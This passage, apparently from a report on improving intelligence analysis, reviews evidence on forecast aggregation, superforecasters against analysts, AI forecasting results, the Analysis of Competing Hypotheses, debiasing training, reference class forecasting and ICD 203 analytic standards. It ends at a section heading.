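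The formula can badly underestimate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose that three reviewers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 2 and 4 percent. Their mean log-odds correspond to 2 percent, and doubling those log-odds gives 0.04 percent, or about 1 in 2,400. But if catastrophes of this kind normally happen 1 percent of the time, two of the reviewers think the risk is higher than usual and none thinks it is lower. Doubling the distance in log-odds from this base rate, instead of from 50 percent, gives 4 percent, nearly a hundred times as high. An organisation that copied the tournament's formula without considering base rates could therefore dismiss a risk that its reviewers were collectively worried about.

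Crowds are fairly well calibrated on ordinary questions without such adjustment. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

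### Polls and markets

A prediction market needs no formula of this kind, because traders who think the price is wrong have a reason to buy or sell until it changes. People who trade more have more influence on the price, which improves the forecast if they are also better informed. But if few people trade, a mistaken price can stand for days.

A market's rules also affect its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares two designs in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Traders in one market could deal only with each other, while the other market had a program that always offered to trade and moved its price after each purchase. The market with the program was more accurate. Market prices also seem to leave out some of what participants know. In another experiment, researchers got better forecasts by combining prices with people's stated probabilities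 than by using prices alone.

These differences between polls and markets turn out to be important for the most famous claim about superforecasters.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average analyst with access to secret information. The claim has since spread widely. People usually support it by citing a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues, but they did not compare superforecasters with analysts.

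One study compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market on US intelligence agencies' classified network, using 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The market's error score was 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7 percent lower. That method took the latest forecasts from both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

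*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), argued that the method of combining forecasts probably explains part of the Good Judgment Project's lead over the analysts. The project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market. The project had a large lead only when a good formula combined its forecasts, and nobody applied that formula to the analysts' forecasts.

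Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, which usually exaggerates an advantage. Here the exaggeration is probably small, because several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of the winner. The advantage may also have had other causes, such as the project paying its forecasters. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that analysts specialise while the questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been trading on the price of the rouble.

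Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepted much of this. They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that no data exist on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, and that imprecise wording on the company's own website had added to the confusion. They noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his figure may have come from an earlier year.

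They did offer indirect evidence in favour of superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from the project's best formula on the same questions. That formula had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7 percent a year earlier, so the superforecasters' market might well have beaten the analysts' market too.

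This reply has some merit, because it suggests that markets can do well if the traders are good enough. In that case, using a market does not fully explain why the analysts' market did poorly. But the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and the lack of a significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally accurate. The evidence supports the claim that a carefully combined poll of amateurs, some of them superforecasters, beat a market of analysts who had access to secrets, which is narrower than the famous claim. To find out whether the people or the formula explained the result, an agency would have to poll its own analysts and combine their forecasts in the same way.

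In other fields, superforecasters have shown little advantage over experts. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 percent better. In the study Arb considered best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Arb also guessed that expertise might matter more in technical subjects such as machine learning, where people have to understand the field before they can predict it.

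### The classified market against written reports

Even a market that is less accurate than a poll may be more accurate than an agency's ordinary reports. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from the agencies' reports and had the classified market's administrators post questions on them. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and those drawn from the reports were 42 points away.

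The traders had newer information, since the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after a report came out. But the market's lead was no larger for questions with longer delays. The market also remained more accurate after the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, which reduced their average error only to 39 points. Neither source was well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events with market probabilities of around 70 percent happened.

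In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on this study, Mandel (2019) objected that the study had mostly measured the readers rather than the reports. Readers had written down their own forecast on the same question before opening each report, and they may have found it hard to disregard. The more accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the more accurate the reports they read appeared to be, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers.

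Mandel then scored the readers' own forecasts, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Individual analysts working alone had done about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could easily be chance. This casts doubt on the idea that the market beat the reports by pooling many people's knowledge. Traders also had other advantages, since they could choose their questions and revise their answers later, while the reports' authors could not.

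Mandel's objection still leaves the reports with a problem, however, because they are ambiguous in a way that a market price is not. For 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, two readers of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points on the probability it implied. These readers were experienced analysts, and a minister reading in a hurry is unlikely to interpret a report more reliably.

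The reports also seem to have helped readers who rejected their conclusions. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. These readers had apparently learned from the report's account of the causes. An agency that replaced reports with a market would lose those explanations, so it makes more sense to use both. To address the uncertainty about accuracy, Mandel proposes a trial in which some analysts answer a set of questions in the usual way and traders in the market answer the same questions.

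### AI forecasters

Most of the methods so far depend on finding good forecasters and persuading them to spend many hours forecasting, and AI has made both much easier. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, combined with a program that guides it through a long research process. The best of these systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions.

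The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
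| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the summer, but the professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August 2026, when the summer contest was still under way. In September The Economist reported that AI beat some of the best human forecasters. Success in an open contest depends partly on luck, so it is weaker evidence than the matches between teams, and de Neufville compares such results to exhibition games. But he also reports a July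 finding by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test called ForecastBench, that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, though a year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

He attributes the improvement largely to how much work AI can do. A system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can look up base rates for almost every part of a question, where a person would have to guess. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But AI forecasters make some familiar mistakes, such as trusting their own reasoning too much, and they cannot open some web pages that people can.

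Choosing which forecasts to combine matters as much with AI systems as with people. The AI team in the summer match consisted of the ten best systems. Wilson also scored a team of all 274 systems, which lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. An organisation that averaged every available AI forecast would have lost most of the improvement in AI forecasting since 2024.

Money and time used to be serious obstacles to using good forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters means spending thousands of dollars and waiting several weeks. With AI, an agency can ask hundreds of questions about a single decision and ask them again whenever the news changes.

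The most important questions for a decision are often conditional, such as how likely an accident is if a company launches a product now, and how likely it is if the company waits. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the company either launches or waits, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Alexander lists them among the things researchers have yet to test AI on properly. Most of the evidence on human forecasters doesn't test them properly either. That evidence also comes from questions that close within months, while some of the gravest dangers may take decades to appear.

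## Structured techniques and training against bias

Most intelligence analysts write reports rather than work in forecasting teams or trade in prediction markets. Agencies have mainly tried to improve their judgment by teaching them step-by-step methods called structured analytic techniques. An analyst might list the assumptions behind a conclusion and check each one, or ask a colleague to play devil's advocate. Brainstorming and alternative scenarios are supposed to help analysts think of outcomes they would otherwise miss.

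Researchers have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) more than most structured techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. The US government's 2009 handbook of techniques calls ACH highly effective but cites no evidence.

### How the technique works

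An analyst using ACH goes through eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another and between them cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (highly consistent).
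4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would show whether the conclusion is right.

The early steps might have helped analysts assess Iraq's aluminium tubes. An analyst convinced that the tubes were centrifuge parts would have had to add a column for artillery rockets and judge how well each fact about the tubes fitted each use.

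The fifth step is much harder to defend, because the analyst ignores all the positive ratings. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so an analyst who follows the rule picks B, even though four of the five pieces fit A very well and hardly anything supports B.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, uses evidence both for and against a hypothesis. It requires estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. The probabilities below are invented to match the ratings.

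| Evidence | Rating for A | Chance of seeing it if A is true | Rating for B | Chance of seeing it if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 |

If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, the chance of seeing all five is the product of each column, which is 0.082 for A and 0.030 for B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with and nothing else is possible, then

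P(A given the evidence) = 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.030) = 0.73

A is nearly three times as likely as B, although the ACH score favours B. One strong piece of contrary evidence can outweigh four supporting ones. B becomes more likely than A if the fifth piece, the contrary one, would turn up less than about 7 percent of the time when A is true. But a rating of −2 doesn't distinguish a 20 percent chance from a 2 percent chance.

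The ACH score also leaves out the base rate, and the eight steps don't include looking one up. If A had only a 10 percent chance to begin with, the same evidence would raise it to about 23 percent, and B would still be more likely.

Counting only contrary evidence resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which a theory can be refuted but never proved. But Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as that a certain country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary fact rarely disproves these.

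The scores can also vary between analysts who agree about nearly everything. Suppose three analysts think five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and three others count somewhat more strongly against B. They all score the first five at −1 each, which gives A a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely, scores all three pieces against B at −2 for a total of −6, and picks A. The second gives two of them −2 and the other −1, which makes a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, scores all three at −1 for a total of −3, and picks B.

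### A trial with 50 British analysts

These objections are theoretical, and even a flawed rule might help people who would otherwise reason worse. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines analysts' written work from a randomised trial that tested this at a British intelligence organisation. Of the 50 analysts, 25 had half a day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The other 25 worked however they liked and were trained afterwards.

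The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each of these was in each tribe. The correct answers below come from Bayes' theorem, assuming the 12 facts are independent.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
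|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| Bango | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| Conda | 30 percent | 46 percent |
| Dengo | 45 percent | 31 percent |

Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and those who did not use it missed by 21. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference between the two groups of analysts was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a substantial harm. In the written work, 9 of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the right tribe as the most likely, compared with 8 of 24 in the other group.

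ACH did help with one part of the task, rating how useful each of the 12 facts was. The ratings of analysts using ACH followed the facts' real value much more closely than those of the other group, with an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.17. But analysts who rated the facts better were also more accurate about the tribes only in the group that didn't use ACH. A plausible explanation is that ACH made people look carefully at each fact but gave them a poor way of combining them.

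The written work also shows that only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the other 25. Someone who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the population shares would have had an error of about 0.095, less than half that of either group, though they would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely.

Most analysts did not follow the scoring rule, so it can't be blamed for all of this. Only five of those using ACH counted just the contrary evidence, as the rule requires, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues also found that 16 of the untrained analysts had drawn a matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared people who had been taught a method and partly followed it with people who had invented something similar. It is a fair test of the training, which is what an agency pays for, but a weak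 test of the method as Heuer wrote it.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Many of the errors were simple. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. They added up to 154 percent on average without ACH and 177 percent with it. People often make this mistake when they judge several possibilities one at a time, because they find some support for each and don't lower the others enough. When the analysts judged only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100 percent.

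The researchers corrected the four probabilities by finding the closest set that added up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each loses 5 points and they become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error by 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15. Also averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts.

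An agency could copy this at almost no cost, but these percentages make it look more impressive than it is. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, because they average out at about 25 percent for each tribe. That estimate has an error of only 0.135, which is smaller than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Using 50 analysts and two statistical steps brought the error down to 0.09, about what anyone could have got by copying out the population shares.

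Averaging the analysts' answers drew out some real knowledge. The average ranked the four tribes better as more analysts were included, while adding more random answers brought no such improvement.

The task was also artificial. Analysts at work rarely have exact percentages, guaranteed truthful sources and a complete list of hypotheses. Defenders of ACH can fairly say that Heuer designed it for less clearly defined problems. The researchers reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This is reasonable for combining evidence, but ACH might also help people think of hypotheses they would have overlooked, and the trial could not test this because the analysts were given all four hypotheses. The participants were also fairly new to the job, with 14 months' experience on average.

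### Other tests of the technique

The most favourable result comes from Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant who ran two experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found significant advantages in the structured approach. Folker thought the result was relevant to an old dispute about whether analysis is an art or a science. He wrote that agencies should measure analysts' intuition and select those with the best records if it is an art, but train analysts to choose and apply the right method if it is a science.

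Folker's results were less clear than this suggests, since structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in the other. The two approaches he describes are also compatible. The tournaments improved forecasts both by selecting people with good records and by training them.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, as it was designed to do. Their 24 participants, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, studied the 1989 explosion that killed sailors in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. They weighed three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others.

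Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The researchers ordered them so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the device, but the full set contained the least evidence against friction. Participants generally recognised evidence against their existing view, but gave it less weight than evidence for it. ACH reduced this bias only among those who had never worked as analysts. The experienced participants were less biased to begin with, so there was less for ACH to correct. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

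Later experiments have been less favourable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work than the puzzle about tribes. People who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique. They also note that when Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario, it did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. In a study of 191 law students judging whether a suspect was guilty, those trained in ACH reached much the same conclusions as those who had only read about bias. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

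Even the layout of the matrix may be a mistake. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw Heuer's layout, which is the reverse. This is probably because they could read all the evidence on one hypothesis in a single row before moving on to the next.

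Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer supposed. When 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets weighed evidence for and against two hypotheses, 66 percent balanced both kinds, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 percent relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH instructs. Nearly everyone in the balanced group changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who used only contrary evidence. Training the whole group in ACH would teach most of them to reason worse than they already did, in order to help the 19 percent who relied on supporting evidence.

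The case that ACH does not make judgments more accurate is therefore fairly strong, though it rests on a handful of mostly small experiments. The steps that make people list rival explanations and examine each fact may well be worth keeping, but an agency could replace the fifth step with a Bayesian calculation, or at least with a rule that starts from a base rate and counts the evidence for and against each explanation.

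### Other techniques

Less rigid methods have done better in some tests. In an online experiment, people who used a flexible technique called TRACE reasoned better than both people who followed a fixed order of steps and people who had no help. The fixed technique was only loosely based on ACH, since it had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence, so the result is better evidence about rigid sequences in general than about ACH. It also concerns the quality of the reasoning, not the accuracy of the conclusions.

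Another approach is to break an argument into its claim, its evidence and the assumption that connects them, following a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* tested the scheme by having people use it to analyse two articles. It helped them evaluate and explain the argument of one article but not the other. Participants found the scheme difficult, and their diagrams of the same text varied greatly.

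Brainstorming and devil's advocacy have more experimental support than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but how well they work depends on how people carry them out. Five people talking in a room produce fewer ideas than five people working separately, even when duplicates are counted only once. An agency that wants ideas should therefore have analysts write their own lists before they meet.

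Devil's advocacy has improved predictions and decisions in some laboratory studies. In others, it did not make people reconsider their assumptions, and sometimes they became more confident in their original view. One likely reason is that colleagues can discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and then feel they have dealt with the opposition. A devil's advocate who brings facts the group hasn't seen should be harder to dismiss.

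Scenarios have mixed results too. Scenario training modestly improved accuracy in IARPA's forecasting tournament, but in two earlier experiments by Tetlock, people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Describing a possible future in detail tends to make it seem more likely than it is. Supporters reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen.

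### What the agencies know about their own techniques

Agencies could have settled many of these questions by testing their techniques at work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies had done little such testing. In interviews in 2014, managers, analysts and methods specialists indicated that none of their agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what effect this had. The agencies' regular reviews of report quality did not cover the techniques either.

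The RAND researchers then read some reports themselves.

| Reports | Number read | Clearly based on or using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 2 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four subjects, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Ten years after Congress required alternative analysis, most of the reports showed no sign of a structured technique. Analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, but the researchers thought this unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, which usually described the analysts' methods.

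Reports that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue and described a single future. One CIA assessment that used a technique identified four assumptions behind a widely held view, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if it were false. Artner and colleagues thought this useful for specialists, though probably not for a senior official who wanted a single answer.

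This is weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts chose when to use them, and may have chosen subjects where the outcome was clearly uncertain. The reviewers knew which reports had used a technique, and they did not compare the reports with later events. They presented their review as a pilot for a larger study.

Many analysts told RAND that the techniques take too long, especially when a report is due the same day. Supporters answer that an hour spent on structure early in a project saves time later in editing and in negotiating with colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured whether the techniques save time overall. Analysts may also fill in a matrix because their manager expects one, after they have already made up their minds.

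Defenders make a better case for the techniques when they set accuracy aside and argue that the techniques are meant to give policymakers insight and to let others see how an analyst reached a conclusion. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of intelligence to the work of football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score. On this view, comparing analysts' probabilities with the right answer doesn't test whether the techniques serve their purpose.

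This argument has some merit, particularly for catastrophes. Better calibration would not have helped American agencies with the 1956 upheavals in eastern Europe, because nobody had thought to forecast them. A technique that led analysts to consider such an event would have been valuable even if it made their probability estimates slightly less accurate.

But an agency can test insight and transparency too. To test insight, it could randomly assign some reports to use a technique, wait two years, and count how many of the important surprises each group had mentioned. To test transparency, it could ask readers to explain why the analyst reached the conclusion and which fact would change it. RAND's evidence suggests that transparency isn't guaranteed, since most of the papers with scenarios in one of its samples did not explain where the scenarios had come from.

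### Short training against bias

Training can also target the biases directly, without giving people a procedure to follow. *Debiasing Decisions*, a 2015 paper by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, describes two experiments from IARPA-funded research on this kind of training. In a single session, participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched a video that explained the biases and how to avoid them. One experiment dealt with confirmation bias and two others, and the second dealt with three more, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears.

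The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two or more months later. The videos reduced it by about 19 percent at both points. People also improved on kinds of problems the training had not covered. No one has shown effects lasting nearly as long for Friedman's two-minute text about overconfidence.

The usual doubt about such results is that people tested for bias just after being taught about it know what the researchers want. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case as part of their ordinary coursework. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. Nobody told the students that the case was connected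 to the training, and the course timetable determined whether each student was trained before or after solving it.

Trained students were 29 percent less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggest that they had looked harder for contrary evidence. The task was closer to a real decision than anything in the research on ACH.

In this case, however, the first idea was wrong, so a student who had learned only to distrust first ideas would have done well. If the first idea had been right, the same lesson might have made the student's choice worse. A fair test would include both kinds of case. The students also had no career or launch schedule at stake, and they decided on paper, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to persuade their managers.

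This training has been tested on larger samples than ACH, with clearer benefits, and it takes no extra time after the session. But these experiments measured bias, and less biased analysts aren't always more accurate. The tournament's short course in probability is still the better choice for an agency that wants accurate forecasts, because it improved predictions of real events.

### Reference class forecasting of public projects

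Planners of railways and roads make a related mistake. They estimate the cost of a project by adding up its parts and leave too little for things going wrong, partly from optimism and partly because a low estimate helps to get a project approved. Reference class forecasting is a way of correcting the estimate without having to change how the planners think. It has three steps:

1. Find a set of similar projects that are already finished.
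2. Work out how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Choose an acceptable chance of going over budget, and raise the new estimate by the percentage that would have kept enough of the old projects within theirs.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, using figures prepared by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI.

| Type of project | Increase for a 50 percent chance of overrun | Increase for a 20 percent chance of overrun |
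|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15 percent | 32 percent |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23 percent | 55 percent |
| Rail | 40 percent | 57 percent |

A railway that its planners expect to cost £100 million would therefore have a budget of £140 million if ministers accept an even chance of an overrun, or £157 million if they accept only a one-in-five chance. The increase is based on cost overruns on other railways, so the planners' confidence in their own project doesn't affect it.

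The method was used early on in Edinburgh, where the promoters of a tram line had estimated in 2004 that it would cost £320 million, including an allowance for risk. Judging by the reference class, the budget would have to be £400 million to keep the chance of an overrun to one in five. The city eventually built a somewhat different line, which opened in 2014 and cost £776 million. Inflation accounts for part of the gap, and the change of route makes the comparison rough, but even £400 million seems to have been much too low. The method moved the estimate in the right direction but could not prevent the contract disputes that followed.

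Overruns can shrink after such a reform without any benefit to the public. Suppose a railway budgeted at £100 million costs £140 million, an overrun of 40 percent. If the reform raises the budget to £140 million, the overrun disappears, but the railway costs the same. The public gains only if ministers who see the higher figure cancel a bad project, choose a cheaper one or set aside the money in time. A generous budget could even raise costs if contractors and managers spend what is available. To show a benefit, an auditor would need to compare which projects ministers approved before and after the reform and what those projects finally cost, allowing for changes in contracts and management over the same years.

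Reference class forecasting still has an advantage over ACH because it starts from the base rate, a step that Heuer left out. An official can also apply it to someone else's estimate without that person's cooperation. But it needs a good number of finished, comparable cases, which is a stricter requirement than ACH's. The Department for Transport could draw on the records of many completed roads and railways, but promoters of an entirely new kind of project have no such records.

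## Written standards and the wording of probability

Unlike structured techniques, which are meant to guide analysts while they think, written standards apply to the finished report, so an agency can enforce them without watching anyone work. The main example is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007 to carry out the 2004 reform law. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments, and every American intelligence agency must follow it.

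### What the directive requires

Analysts must be objective, keep politics out of their judgments, deliver reports in time to be useful and use all available information. They must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which reviewers use to grade reports.

| Standard | What a report must do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of its major judgments and explain the doubts about them |
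| Distinguishing | Keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications for them |
| Logic | Argue clearly and acknowledge important contrary evidence |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible, including difficult ones |
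| Visuals | Use charts, maps or pictures where they help |

Under these rules, the 2002 estimate on Iraq would have had to state its assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons and explain what would follow if that assumption was wrong.

Reviewers rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of the standards. ODNI chooses subjects to review each year and reports its findings to Congress. Each agency also grades its own reports and sends ODNI an annual account. In ODNI's reviews, two people assess a report and discuss their ratings, and a third person checks the result. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), a paper from the government's National Intelligence University, adds that ODNI publishes exemplary reports every year and has distributed tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards.

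In the version of the scale that Marcoci and colleagues used, the accuracy standard grades how definite a judgment is rather than whether it is correct. Its three grades are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", and the researchers gave "unconditioned" the most points. A report that wrongly stated, without qualification, that Iraq had chemical weapons could therefore have received full marks for accuracy.

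In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found that nobody had properly tested whether reviewers agree, whether high ratings go to well-reasoned reports, or whether those reports are more accurate. They ran two experiments on agreement and reasoning and left accuracy for later research.

### Whether reviewers agree

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports that people had written to solve self-contained reasoning puzzles, with three students rating each report. The students were familiar with marking schemes but new to the intelligence scale, and they had about half an hour with it before rating and no training. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was only 0.29, where 0 means that scores for the same report differ as much as scores for different reports and 1 means perfect agreement. This is evidence against some critics'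 view that the standards are just common sense, because if they were, untrained people should have applied them more consistently.

In the second experiment, 36 other students first practised for 45 minutes in groups of two or three, and each group had to agree on ratings for a sample report. Agreement among three raters rose to 0.61.

This probably exaggerates the benefit of practice. The researchers reused only the 13 reports on which the first students had agreed least, so agreement was likely to improve somewhat by chance. Students who had practised together then rated the same report, and may have learned their own group's interpretation of the scale rather than one everybody shared. Only ten reports had three raters, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement to very high agreement. Practice also did not reduce disagreement about sourcing, accuracy and logic, arguably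 the most important standards.

*Better Together*, the later and larger study by Marcoci and colleagues, gives firmer numbers. Fifteen people with postgraduate experience in the humanities had two hours of training, then each rated the same 64 reports over four days. The researchers calculated how reliable the result would be if an agency averaged the ratings of different numbers of people.

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
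|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By a common convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or more is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. A single rater was therefore unreliable, while three together were just good enough. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' errors, as it does with forecasts. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters should have a reliability of about

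R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.37, this gives about 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers measured.

A reliability of 0.37 also means that nearly two thirds of the variation in single raters' scores came from something other than differences between the reports. That matters for analysts' careers because a law passed in December 2022 requires agencies to tell Congress how they factor compliance with the directive into promotions and bonuses. If a manager working alone grades one or two of an analyst's reports, the analyst's bonus could depend more on which manager did the grading than on the quality of the reports.

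### Whether high ratings mean good reasoning

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman compared the students' ratings with those of experts who had scored the same reports from 0 to 100 without using the intelligence scale. The correlation was 0.29 without practice and 0.61 with it.

The experts were members of the research project who knew the puzzles well and had long experience of marking written work. Their agreement with one another doesn't prove they were right. Students and experts may both have preferred fluent reports to clumsy ones, which would produce a correlation even if neither group was good at judging the reasoning. The puzzles also included all the information needed to solve them, which is rarely true of real intelligence problems. The result is encouraging but only moderate evidence that the scale identifies good reasoning.

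The ratings also depend on how reviewers combine the scores for each standard. If they add them up, a good chart can make up for a broken argument. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman therefore tried requiring a report to reach a minimum level on every standard to earn a given grade, with stricter minimums for most of the standards on evidence and reasoning. This seems fairer, but three trained raters agreed less when they used it (0.49 instead of 0.61). An easier improvement is to drop the standard on visuals, which in *Better Together* raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

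### Whether rigorous reports are more accurate

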